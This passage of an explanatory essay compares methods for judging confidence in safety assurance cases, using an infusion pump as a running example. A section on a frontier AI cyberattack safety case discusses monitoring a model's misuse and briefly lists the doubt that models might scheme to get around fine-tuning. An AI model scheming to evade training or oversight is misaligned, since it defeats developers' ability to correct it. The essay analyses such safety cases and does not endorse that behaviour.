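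The levels still depend on engineers' judgement, and Diemert and colleagues have no general formula for combining them. They also don't require developers to resolve every doubt, which they consider impractical for real systems. They let developers decide how much doubt to accept at each step, so two teams could reach different levels from the same evidence. But because the teams have to write down their reasons, an assessor can at least see where they disagree.

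### No credit for eight out of ten

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, also accept eliminative arguments, but in their logic, ruling out only some of the ways of failing does not partly justify the claim. To argue that the pump is safe, the maker would start from the opposite claim, "the pump is unsafe", and try to refute it. Below this claim it would list the ten possible failures, joined by "or", because any one of them would make the pump unsafe.

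Each claim is true, false or unsupported. After the maker has refuted eight possibilities, either of the other two might still make the pump unsafe. "The pump is safe" and "the pump is unsafe" are therefore both unsupported, as they were before the maker had refuted anything.

Refuting all ten would not be enough either, because there might be an eleventh. Bloomfield and colleagues note that such reasoning is valid only if the list covers every way the claim could be false. The whole case therefore depends on the list being complete, so possible incompleteness is not just one more doubt to count. The FDA wants a separate argument for completeness.

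Bloomfield and colleagues calculate confidence as a probability, but they use it to decide where more work is needed and how much evidence a less risky system requires, not to pass or fail a case. They also see little merit in combining levels such as "low" and "high", which Diemert and colleagues do. The pump's case remains unfinished unless the maker can justify accepting the two open possibilities as residual doubts.

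This seems too harsh as an account of evidence. Anyone would rather use the pump after its maker has ruled out eight ways it could fail than before it has ruled out any. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish justification for a claim, which comes from the argument and its evidence, from justification for believing it, which comes from eliminating doubts. Ruling out the eight failures can give an assessor more reason to believe that the pump is safe, even though the maker has not yet established that it is.

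## Must an argument be sound before its strength is graded?

In Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, developers first make the argument sound, and then they and outside critics try to defeat it. Only an argument that survives gets a confidence estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore not yet put a number on an assessor's trust in the pump, even though the assessor may have more reason to trust it now that its maker has ruled out eight of the ten failures. The framework leaves little room for a partly justified case, although developers can keep some small doubts.

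### Logic first, numbers last

Bloomfield and Rushby separate two checks on an argument. An argument is valid if every claim connects to the top claim and every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption or an accepted doubt. Software can check this. The argument is sound if its premises are also true. People have to judge this by reading the written reason for each step and deciding whether the claim above must be true if the claims below it are.

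A step in a safety argument often needs a "side-claim" to justify it. For an argument based on a list of hazards, the side-claim must state that the list is complete and that the maker has considered the hazards both individually and in combination. The side-claim needs support too, such as evidence that the maker diligently followed a recognised method of hazard analysis.

Critics then attach defeaters to claims. Once a claim has a defeater, it counts as unsupported until the developers have investigated. If the defeater is wrong, they record why, so that later assessors with the same worry can find the answer.

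The confidence calculation comes last because its result can hide a flawed step in the argument. If an assessor is 95% confident in nineteen subclaims and almost sure that the twentieth is false, her average confidence is still about 90%. Graydon and Holloway used examples like this to criticize several methods of calculating confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would stop before the average was calculated, because nobody could judge the twentieth subclaim true. Once an argument is sound, a confidence estimate can show which subclaims assessors accepted with less certainty than the rest.

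### Indefeasible but not certain

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard of indefeasible justification requires developers to search for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. They can then stop working on the case, even without certainty.

Some uncertainty remains even then. For example, two sensors might fail on the same day in a system built to withstand one failure. Spending more would reduce this uncertainty without eliminating it, so developers have to balance cost against confidence.

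Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, explain that a case can be indefeasible despite remaining doubts if its authors know about them, have examined them and have consciously accepted them. It is not indefeasible if there may be doubts they don't know about. Suppose one maker tests its pump near mobile phones and accepts the small chance that future phones will cause more interference, while another never considers phones. Only the first maker has dealt with the doubt, even if the two pumps turn out to be equally reliable.

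Taken literally, this standard is impossible to meet, because there may always be doubts that nobody has thought of. In practice, developers can only be confident that no such doubt would matter, and confidence comes in degrees. A team that has searched for hazards for a year can be more confident than one that has searched for a week. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that assessors need only decide, yes or no, whether the search was thorough enough, but to decide that, assessors have to judge how thorough it was.

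### Steps that only suggest their conclusion

In a deductive step, the claim must be true if the subclaims are, whereas in an inductive step the subclaims only make it likely. Toulmin gives an inductive example: hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The engineers who first developed safety cases drew on Toulmin's work because they knew they could not foresee everything that might affect safety. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about AI and cyberattacks, and they expect a typical safety case to contain both kinds of step. People who accept inductive steps think that every useful safety argument leaves some doubt, and that assessors should ask how much.

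Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, argues that assessors cannot answer that question. If the subclaims only suggest the claim, the argument must be missing an assumption that would close the gap, since otherwise the step would be a fallacy. If the developers know the assumption, they should add it. If they don't, they can't estimate how likely it is to be false.

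Bloomfield and Rushby retell a story from the Second World War that shows how much an unstated assumption can matter. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to put extra armour on its planes. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which suggested that the fuselage needed the armour. This inference assumes that the lost planes had been hit in the same places as the ones that returned. Abraham Wald realised that planes hit badly in the engine had not come back, and advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes. Someone who has to write down why a conclusion must follow is more likely to notice such an assumption.

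Even so, Rushby's argument goes too far. In Toulmin's example, the missing assumption is that Peterson is not one of the few Catholic Swedes. We know what it is, and if 2% of Swedes are Catholic and we know nothing else about Peterson, our doubt should be 2%. If a regulator's records show that one in ten hazard lists later needed an addition, the regulator can estimate the doubt about a new list even without knowing what is missing from it. Rushby could put the 2% into the claim, since it follows deductively that a Swede picked at random has a 2% chance of being Catholic. He could treat the regulator's records as evidence for the side-claim that the new list is complete. The doubt would be just as large, but readers could see where in the argument it was.

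There is also an objection from the philosophy of science that all the steps in a safety argument may really be inductive, because they may have exceptions that nobody can list in full. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, but not if someone is hammering one end flat or has encased part of it in something unyielding. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought the impossibility of listing every such exception was a real problem for our understanding of scientific theories, though others disagree.

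Rushby accepts that we can't be certain we have thought of every exception, but he sees no practical benefit in calling every step inductive. Critics can look for a missing exception if developers commit to a list of the only ones that matter, but they have little to attack if developers write only that a claim holds and there may be exceptions. This is a good reason to write deductive steps, although it does not make their conclusions any more certain.

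Rushby also accepts that a safety case as a whole is inductive, because test results and other evidence never strictly imply a claim about the system. He wants assessors to weigh the evidence for each of the lowest claims, treat the claim as a "settled fact" once the evidence passes a threshold, and use only logic from there up. Both sides agree that doubt will remain but disagree about where in the argument to put it. If all the doubt is in the lowest claims, assessors can check each step above them separately.

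The drawback is that subclaims strong enough to imply the top claim may be hard to support with evidence. Rushby replies that developers who cannot build a better argument for their design should change the design. This is reasonable advice for the pump. If the nurse had to confirm each dose on a screen, the maker could more easily show that a double-struck key is harmless.

Assurance 2.0 allows exceptions. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby wanted steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". By 2025, they allowed a residual doubt to represent a missing part of an inductive step. Developers can therefore leave a gap in the reasoning if they label it and show that the risk is small enough.

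### Which doubts may stay?

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into four classes by comparing their risk with the threshold for concern.

| Class | Risk | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt is above the threshold for concern | Eliminate or mitigate it |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Keep track of the total |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in number and combined severity | The group may stay |
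| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are below the threshold together | They may stay |

Each warning that an automated software check leaves for a human reviewer to settle is a minor doubt. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious fault, and each reviewed warning has a one-in-20,000 chance of hiding such a fault. Ten warnings together have about a one-in-2,000 chance, which is below the threshold, but a hundred have about a one-in-200 chance, which is above it. Warnings about programming style might be negligible however many there were.

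Residual doubts also differ in where they arise. Barrett and colleagues take three kinds from Bloomfield and Rushby: doubts about whether the reasoning is deductive, about the evidence, and about whether a valid step holds in the actual context of use. Barrett and colleagues add a fourth kind, contextual doubt, about outside conditions that the developers don't control, such as a hospital installing new wireless equipment after buying the pump.

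Some doubts are very hard to classify. The AI case that Barrett and colleagues studied relies on monitoring to detect any new type of cyberattack within a day. To accept a doubt about the monitoring, the developers would have to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it could do. This is hard because the case relies on monitoring for attacks that nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues found no method for this estimate in Assurance 2.0, and suggest that developers might instead argue that the system is resilient enough to cope. If the developers can't show that the risk is low enough, the case is not ready, which seems right.

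Applying the threshold still involves degrees, because developers have to estimate and compare risks before they can set a doubt aside. The doubt is then left out of the logical assessment, so the argument for a pump with forty acceptable doubts can be as "sound" as the argument for a pump with none. If the limit is fifty, the fifty-first doubt changes the verdict though it hardly changes the risk. The rules also require developers to add up doubts of the same kind but do not explicitly require a total across kinds, so several groups could each be just below the threshold and exceed it together. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers give each residual doubt a number and include it in the confidence estimate, which can later recover some of the information left out of the logical assessment.

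Still, this differs from grading the whole case, because strength in one part cannot make up for a serious doubt in another. Nobody has tested whether interference can make the pump deliver a fatal dose, and the maker has no other evidence that it can't. That doubt is significant however thoroughly the maker has dealt with the eight other hazards.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose a stricter method inspired by Assurance 2.0. They call a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that judgment, and otherwise uncertain. Knowledge is strong if the evidence is consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and methods are trustworthy. In their example, software was as good as human experts at finding cracks in test images. But the experts might have found more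 cracks by inspecting the structure itself, so the claim that the software matched a physical inspection was uncertain. Hafver and colleagues say that nobody should accept an argument while such uncertainties remain. They also warn against turning the three values into probabilities, which would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. But people still have to decide when knowledge is strong enough, so this method has a threshold too.

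### A weaker claim or less confidence?

Developers who cannot remove a doubt might keep a strong claim and report less confidence in it, or they might weaken the claim. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an AI developer who could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or only that the probability of harm above a certain amount is no more than a stated figure. The developer would probably be more confident in the second claim.

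Bloomfield and Rushby give an example using safety integrity levels, which run from 1 (least strict) to 4 (strictest). Developers might be 90% confident that part of a system meets level 3 and, with some further modelling and assumptions, 99% confident that it is better than level 2. They could argue that the second statement passes the threshold for evidence even if the first does not.

A probability stated in a claim also has a different use from confidence in the claim. If a regulator needs to know how often a pump will fail, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating the failure rate in the claim and supporting it with evidence and statistical theory. They consider the absolute values of figures for confidence in a claim much less meaningful, and use them mainly to compare arguments or parts of an argument.

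A maker may have to weaken a claim considerably before the evidence supports it. The study of thirty nurses found no double strikes. If those nurses were typical, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that a double strike happens at most about one time in ten when a nurse programs the pump. The study supports this claim well, but the claim would not reassure any hospital. To claim a rate of at most one in a million with the same confidence, the maker would need about three million trials without a double strike.

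If the maker instead limits the claim to wards with no strong transmitters, somebody has to keep the transmitters out. Under a rule from Hafver and colleagues, developers may rely on such an assumption if they can enforce it, if they can detect when it fails and respond, or if they can reasonably require somebody else to control it. A hospital can probably control which machines its staff bring into an intensive care unit, but it would find it much harder to control visitors' phones.

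Under Assurance 2.0, the pump's maker cannot make up for a missing test by reporting less confidence in the stronger claim. It must run the test or weaken the claim. A precise restriction is also more useful to the hospital than a confidence figure. Nurses can act on "keep strong transmitters away", but knowing that the maker is 80% confident in the pump doesn't tell them what to avoid.

### What does a lower assurance level justify?

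Many standards require less evidence when a failure would do less harm. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets objectives that developers must meet, such as ensuring that each detailed requirement can be verified. They must meet some of these "with independence", which means that someone other than the author of the work has to check it. Rushby gives these figures for the four levels:

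| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

If the argument that the software is correct is sound only when all 71 objectives are met, it should fail when the guidelines drop 45 of them. In 2015, Rushby called the arguments behind the lower levels "deliberately flawed". People who accept inductive steps don't see this as a problem, because meeting fewer objectives still gives some support, and less dangerous software needs less. But their view gives little guidance on which objectives to drop, as long as the rest still suggest that the software is correct.

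Rushby considers three ways to weaken an argument. He rejects the first, dropping a subclaim, because the conclusion then no longer follows.

The second is to keep every subclaim but accept weaker evidence. Suppose the pump's software should stop the infusion if the line is blocked, the battery is low or the door is open. Under the branch coverage standard, two tests could be enough, one in which the software stops the infusion and one in which it doesn't. A stricter standard, MC/DC, also requires tests to show that each condition can stop the infusion by itself, which takes four tests. The two tests might miss a fault that makes the software ignore an open door. DO-178C requires MC/DC only at level A. Bloomfield and Rushby say that an argument can remain sound with branch coverage, but we should be less confident in its conclusion.

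The third way is to restructure the argument. Between levels C and D, DO-178C drops the low-level requirements, which describe in detail how the software should meet its high-level requirements, along with the objectives about them. Developers then have to show directly that the code meets the high-level requirements. This takes a larger step in reasoning, but the argument can still be complete.

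In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby insist on soundness at every level but let developers lower some thresholds for evidence and rigour. On their account, meeting either the 71 objectives of level A or the 26 of level D should justify the whole claim that the software is correct, but level D gives less confidence in it.

However, this makes soundness depend on the stakes. If branch coverage is enough to settle a subclaim for minor software but not for critical software, the same argument with the same evidence can be sound for one use and unsound for another. In ordinary logic, whether a premise is true doesn't depend on what happens if the software fails. "Sound" here seems to mean "well enough supported for this use", which is close to the view that a belief is justified once its support reaches a threshold set by the stakes.

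Rushby considers a related objection, that accepting weaker evidence for a claim is no different from using the same evidence to strongly support a weaker claim, which then only suggests the next claim up. He allows weaker evidence but not steps in which one claim only suggests the next. He says his reason is pragmatic, because assessors have a rigorous way to check deductive steps but not inductive ones.

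Neither side can derive the numbers 71 and 26 from its theory. Much of the support for DO-178C comes from experience instead. Rushby reported in 2015 that no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements. But this record covers whole aircraft, whose most critical software had to meet the strictest objectives, so it is weak evidence of how much level D's 26 objectives achieve by themselves.

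## How is confidence in the parts combined, and can the result be trusted?

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, but an assessor can usually judge only one step at a time. To get a single figure for the top claim, someone has to estimate confidence in each piece of evidence and then combine the estimates step by step. Bloomfield and Rushby do this only for arguments they have already judged sound. Their 2025 report contains several rules for combining confidence, which give results ranging from 55% to 99.7% for the same three subclaims.

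### From the evidence upwards

The calculation starts with the step from something measured to something useful. For the pump, an assessor would estimate how likely the alarm is to sound when a line blocks on a ward, given that it sounded in all 500 simulated blockages. She would then multiply that probability by her confidence in the side-claim, for example that the simulated blockages were like real ones.

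A step higher up with a single subclaim works in the same way, except that the assessor can also mark down the inference itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with 80% confidence in the subclaim, 90% in the side-claim and a factor of 0.95 for the inference:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684

Multiplying assumes that the subclaim and the side-claim are independent. It also counts only the cases in which the whole argument holds. The conclusion might be true even if the side-claim is false, so 68.4% is a minimum for the chance that the conclusion is true.

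### When every subclaim has to be true

Suppose the maker claims that the pump will warn of a blocked line. This claim holds only if the sensor detects the blockage, the software passes on the signal, and the alarm sounds. An assessor is 90%, 85% and 80% confident in these three subclaims, so her doubts are 10%, 15% and 20%.

The safest rule is to add the doubts about the three subclaims, which come to 45%. However the subclaims are related, the chance that at least one is false is at most 45%, so she can be at least 55% confident that all of them are true. The figure is exactly 55% only if no two of the subclaims can be false together.

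If the subclaims are independent, she can multiply her confidence in them, which gives 61.2%. But if the same team built all three parts, learning that one works would make her more confident in the next. She can allow for this with a conditional chain, estimating each subclaim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If her confidence in the software rises to 89% once she assumes the sensor works, and her confidence in the alarm rises to 95% once she assumes both work, the result is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, or 76.1%.

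The figure can't exceed 80%, however the subclaims are related, because a claim that requires all its subclaims to be true can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Pollock's weakest-link rule would give 80%, so if we read his grades as probabilities, it is the most optimistic rule possible for such a claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to add doubts or multiply confidence at every step. They now recommend these rules only for particular kinds of step, because when either is applied throughout, the resulting confidence shrinks at each level of the argument and hardly depends on how the argument works.

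### When subclaims overlap or divide the work

Sometimes several subclaims support the same conclusion by different routes. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging code that a fault might activate. An assessor is 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis. We can picture all the ways the claim could be false as an area, of which each method covers a part. Confidence in the claim is the total area covered:

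confidence = *a* + *b* − overlap

If the two methods are independent, the overlap is *a* × *b*, and the remaining doubt is the product of the two doubts. Here that is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so the assessor is 99.5% confident. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the diversity case.

At the other extreme, static analysis might rule out only problems that testing had already ruled out. Confidence would then stay at 95%, the higher of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby call this containment and see it mainly as a cautious fallback for assessors who can't justify assuming independence. The difference can be large when the evidence is weak. Two subclaims at 49% each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, 49% if they overlap completely and 98% if they don't overlap at all.

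The independence of testing and static analysis is a side-claim that also needs support. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the two methods are diverse enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. They take this to show that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. But the result is lower than the 95% that testing gave alone, so the assessor could raise her confidence by deleting the static analysis. That can't be right, because the tests are still evidence even if the two methods are related. If there is a 90% chance that the methods are diverse enough, which gives 99.5%, and a 10% chance that they aren't, which gives no more than 95%, her confidence should be about 99%.

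Subclaims can also cover different circumstances. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone and 10% from everything else. The assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident in the corresponding subclaims. They take the weighted average, which is 90.5%, and multiply it by 99% confidence that the subclaims together cover all circumstances, which gives 89.6%.

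They compare the rules using three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | Role of the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed, relation unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product | All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | Each builds on the earlier ones | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Simple average | Separate circumstances, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
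| Weighted average | Separate circumstances, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.255 + 0.16 | 0.865 |
| Containment | Same conclusion, complete overlap | Highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | Same conclusion, independent routes | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

(The calculation they print for the weighted average swaps two of the numbers, which would give 0.86.)

Dependence explains only part of this range. It can move the result between 0.55 and 0.8 if the conclusion needs all three subclaims, and between 0.9 and 1 if any one of them is enough. An assessor therefore has to decide first whether the conclusion needs all of its subclaims or only one.

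Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that their rules depart from logic here. Their logical assessment requires every subclaim to be true, but their confidence assessment adds up the doubt that each one removes. Adding makes sense for testing and static analysis, since either could show that there is no unreachable code. It is harder to defend for hazards, because a pump is safe only if it copes with all of them. An assessor who is 80% sure about one group of hazards can't be 90.5% sure about the whole set. If the three subclaims in the hazard example were independent, the chance that all were true would be 68.4%.

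The average, 90.5%, is the chance that the pump would cope with one dangerous situation picked at random in proportion to the weights. That might interest a hospital, but it isn't confidence in the claim that every hazard is under control.

### Separating disbelief from ignorance

Dempster-Shafer theory lets people leave some of their belief uncommitted, so they can distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. Without that option, an assessor who has never looked at a pump's keypad and one who has found equally good evidence for and against its safety might both say they are 50% confident that the keypad is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the theory with a noisy sensor used to identify the colour of a signal light. The sensor's data might support "red" to some extent and "red or yellow" to a further extent, without showing how to divide the second amount between the two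 colours.

In this theory, a claim has a degree of belief and a degree of plausibility, which is one minus the belief in the claim's negation. The gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance. Audun Jøsang restated this as three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The assessor who had never seen the keypad would give the claim 0, 0 and 1, while her colleague might give it 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1.

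Graydon and Holloway reproduce a method by Ayoub and colleagues that combines evidence in this way. In one example, two analyses support the claim that a hazard will be rare enough:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

The method multiplies each number in the first row by each number in the second and discards the products in which one analysis supports the claim and the other opposes it. The discarded products add up to 0.19, so the method divides the rest by 0.81 so that they add up to one. The combined belief is (0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10) / 0.81, or 0.815.

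If neither analysis gave reason for disbelief, this formula would be the same as the product of doubts, and beliefs of 0.7 and 0.5 would combine to 0.85. The two approaches therefore differ only when there is evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat such evidence as a defeater and resolve it before calculating anything. They accept that Dempster-Shafer methods are a plausible way to weigh evidence, but think they poorly represent the logical steps above the evidence. They also note that researchers have proposed many rival combination rules.

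Reporting ignorance separately is useful because a maker that lacks evidence needs to run tests, while one with bad results needs to change the pump. Discarding the conflict is more worrying. If a hazard is rare according to a fault tree but test results suggest otherwise, engineers should find out why before combining the two.

### Seven figures for part of an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied the two older rules, adding doubts and multiplying confidence, to part of a safety case for an AI model. The claim was that if someone used AI for a new type of cyberattack, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. The three subclaims were that monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more, and the model would be offline one day after that. Each subclaim rested on some evidence and a side-claim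 about that evidence, which made six components. The seventh was a side-claim that the three stages would follow each other without delay.

They made up the input figures to illustrate the method:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the three products gives about 22%, and including 80% confidence in the side-claim about delays reduces this to 17%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the other rule gives zero.

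Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven components have the same confidence *p*, then *p*^7 must be 0.95, so each needs about 99.3%. Adding the doubts instead gives almost the same answer, because the doubts are small. With a hundred components, each would need about 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach even 99.3% for claims like these, one of which requires forecasting whether executives would shut down their own product despite the cost.

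Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example with their new rules, leaving out the side-claim about delays, and got the same 22%. Each stage starts where the previous one ends, so they treat the argument as a conditional chain and say that the product is exactly right. The high demands on each component therefore don't come only from using a crude rule.

The product is the chance that the developer meets all three deadlines, but the claim is only that the whole process takes at most seven days. If staff updated the safety case in three days instead of five, they could take three days to remove the model and still finish in time, although the third subclaim would be false. The 22% is therefore a minimum, and the true figure depends on how likely staff are to make up for a missed deadline by finishing another step early.

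Barrett and colleagues also object that under both older rules, adding an uncertain claim always lowers the total, so a thorough case can score worse than a hasty one. This is partly a problem with how people read the scores, since leaving delays between stages out of a case amounts to assuming, with 100% confidence, that there won't be any. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the results by hand, but Barrett and colleagues warn that this is subjective and makes cases harder to compare.

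The figures work better for deciding what to do next. The fragment contains two defeaters: attackers may avoid detection for a long time, and staff may not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting the first would raise the evidence for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and the total from 17% to 25%. Refuting the second would raise the evidence for removal from 0.8 to 0.9, and the total to only 20%. Other things being equal, the developer should investigate the first. Because the rule multiplies all the figures together, this ranking would be the same whatever figures they had chosen for the other five components. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence figures are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values.

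### Asking a language model for the figures

Someone still has to supply the inputs. Barrett and colleagues tested a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. For the experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.

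In each round, every copy gave a probability between 0% and 100%. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds. A copy that repeated the same wrong answer would also get a high weight, though Barrett and colleagues see such consistency as a sign of reliability.

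Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions posted on the forecasting website Metaculus after 1 December 2023. The model's training data ended that October, so it could not have remembered the answers. They report that its forecasts were better calibrated than those of the website's users. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They add that the users had an advantage, because they sometimes had more than six months of extra news. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions that the method got wrong, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

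A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the answers were "yes", someone who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. This is a concern here because the model's forecasts were less extreme than the users'. Answering general forecasting questions is also rather different from judging how well evidence supports a safety claim.

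Barrett and colleagues then applied the method to eight doubts about the cyberattack case. It gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%, including the doubts that developers would be reluctant to shut down a model and that evaluators might bias tests under pressure. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points, so the method is fairly repeatable. But copies of one model may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

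### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods of quantifying confidence from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they recorded what its authors said it could do and their evidence. They then tried to reproduce the authors' example and to alter it so that the method gave an implausible answer. They kept the authors' rules and weights where possible, so that nobody could dismiss a bad result as a misuse of the method.

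They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for this kind of test. A single counterexample does not show that a method is usually wrong, but most of the papers supported their method with only a single plausible example, which is no better as evidence that the method is usually right.

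In one group of counterexamples, confidence stays high despite bad evidence because the rest of the evidence is good. In a case with 21 hazards, the method by Ayoub and colleagues gave the safety claim a belief of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, which made the evidence about one hazard worthless. Belief fell only to 0.765. When they supposed instead that operating records showed a hazard occurring far more often than the limit allowed, belief was still 0.777.

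For Bloomfield and Rushby, the soundness check already rules out such extreme cases. But that protection comes entirely from the check, and averaging is no safer than before. Suppose assessors accept a subclaim as true once their confidence in it reaches 80%. If nineteen subclaims are at 99% and one is at 80%, all of them pass and the average is 98%, although the chance that all twenty are true is at most 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend using the product of the confidences and the sum of the doubts as extra warnings, and an assessor who calculated either would notice the problem.

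The average can also depend on how engineers divide up the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby retell an example with two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If someone replaces the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nothing about the system or the evidence has changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived. They say arguments of this kind usually divide naturally, and confidence in smaller subclaims would change accordingly. For instance, if developers split a test campaign into ten parts, each part would give less confidence than the whole. This is true of evidence but not of hazards, because someone 95% sure that a pump is safe from all electrical faults must be at least 95% sure that it is safe from each kind. Splitting a hazard can therefore only raise confidence that the pump is safe from each part, which makes the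 problem worse.

Their own weighted average is a better reply. If the first subclaim accounts for half the risk, its ten parts must share that half, and the result stays at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway noted that any hazard weights given in the papers were equal, and that the papers did not explain how to choose them. Sensible weights largely remove the objection, but assessors then have to estimate how much of the risk each hazard accounts for.

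The NASA report contains a mistake in a related example. Graydon and Holloway merged nineteen of the 21 hazards into one, leaving three, and reported that belief in safety fell from 0.765 to 0.079, so the method would now reject the case. They seem to have divided by 21 instead of 3. The correct figure is about 0.555, and the case would still pass their rough test, which compares belief with uncertainty. But merging hazards only changes how they are labelled, so even a drop of 0.21 is too large.

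A third counterexample concerns the hazard list. In a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues, 85% confidence that the list was complete gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. These results imply that the network assigned a 96% probability to the argument's premises being adequate even when the list was incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had called the relevant table of probabilities "very arbitrary".

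Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side-claim, so they multiply confidence in the hazards on the list by confidence in the list's completeness. If the first is 90%, the result is 76.5% when the second is 85%, and almost zero when the second is almost zero, in which case they would also reject the argument as unsound. This is much better than the network's answer. But a result near zero means only that the argument has almost certainly failed. The system might still be safe with an incomplete list, since the missing hazard could be harmless or an existing control could happen to deal with it.

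Methods that multiply confidence in the parts can have the opposite fault. Graydon and Holloway tested a method by Cyra and Górski on a case with twenty hazards. They rated their confidence that the hazard was under control as certain for four hazards, very high for thirteen and high for three. The method gave very low confidence in the whole system, the same rating it gave a system with almost no evidence about one of its hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with this criticism and say such results are why they stopped recommending multiplication for general use.

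No combination rule can make up for bad questions. Nair and colleagues proposed a checklist for deciding how far to trust a record of hazards. Its questions include whether a different person checked the record and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined a record written by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another. Both had attended the right workshops, and there was plenty of information showing that they were incompetent. The method could still rate the record as highly trustworthy.

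### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. All 19 used some form of independent or peer review. Twelve had raised defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system, though thirteen others knew about such methods.

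Thirteen of the 19 viewed quantitative methods negatively, and only one was clearly positive. Some doubted that the methods work, or that experts can turn what they know into reliable numbers. One expected trouble if a regulator asked for proof of an 86% confidence figure. Diemert and colleagues also report the view that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others feared that managers would trust a figure because engineers use numbers successfully elsewhere.

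The amount of work is another obstacle. One recent Dempster-Shafer method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with about 500 elements, which would need well over a thousand numbers. Participants also didn't know how to interpret the results, such as whether 82% is enough to deploy a system.

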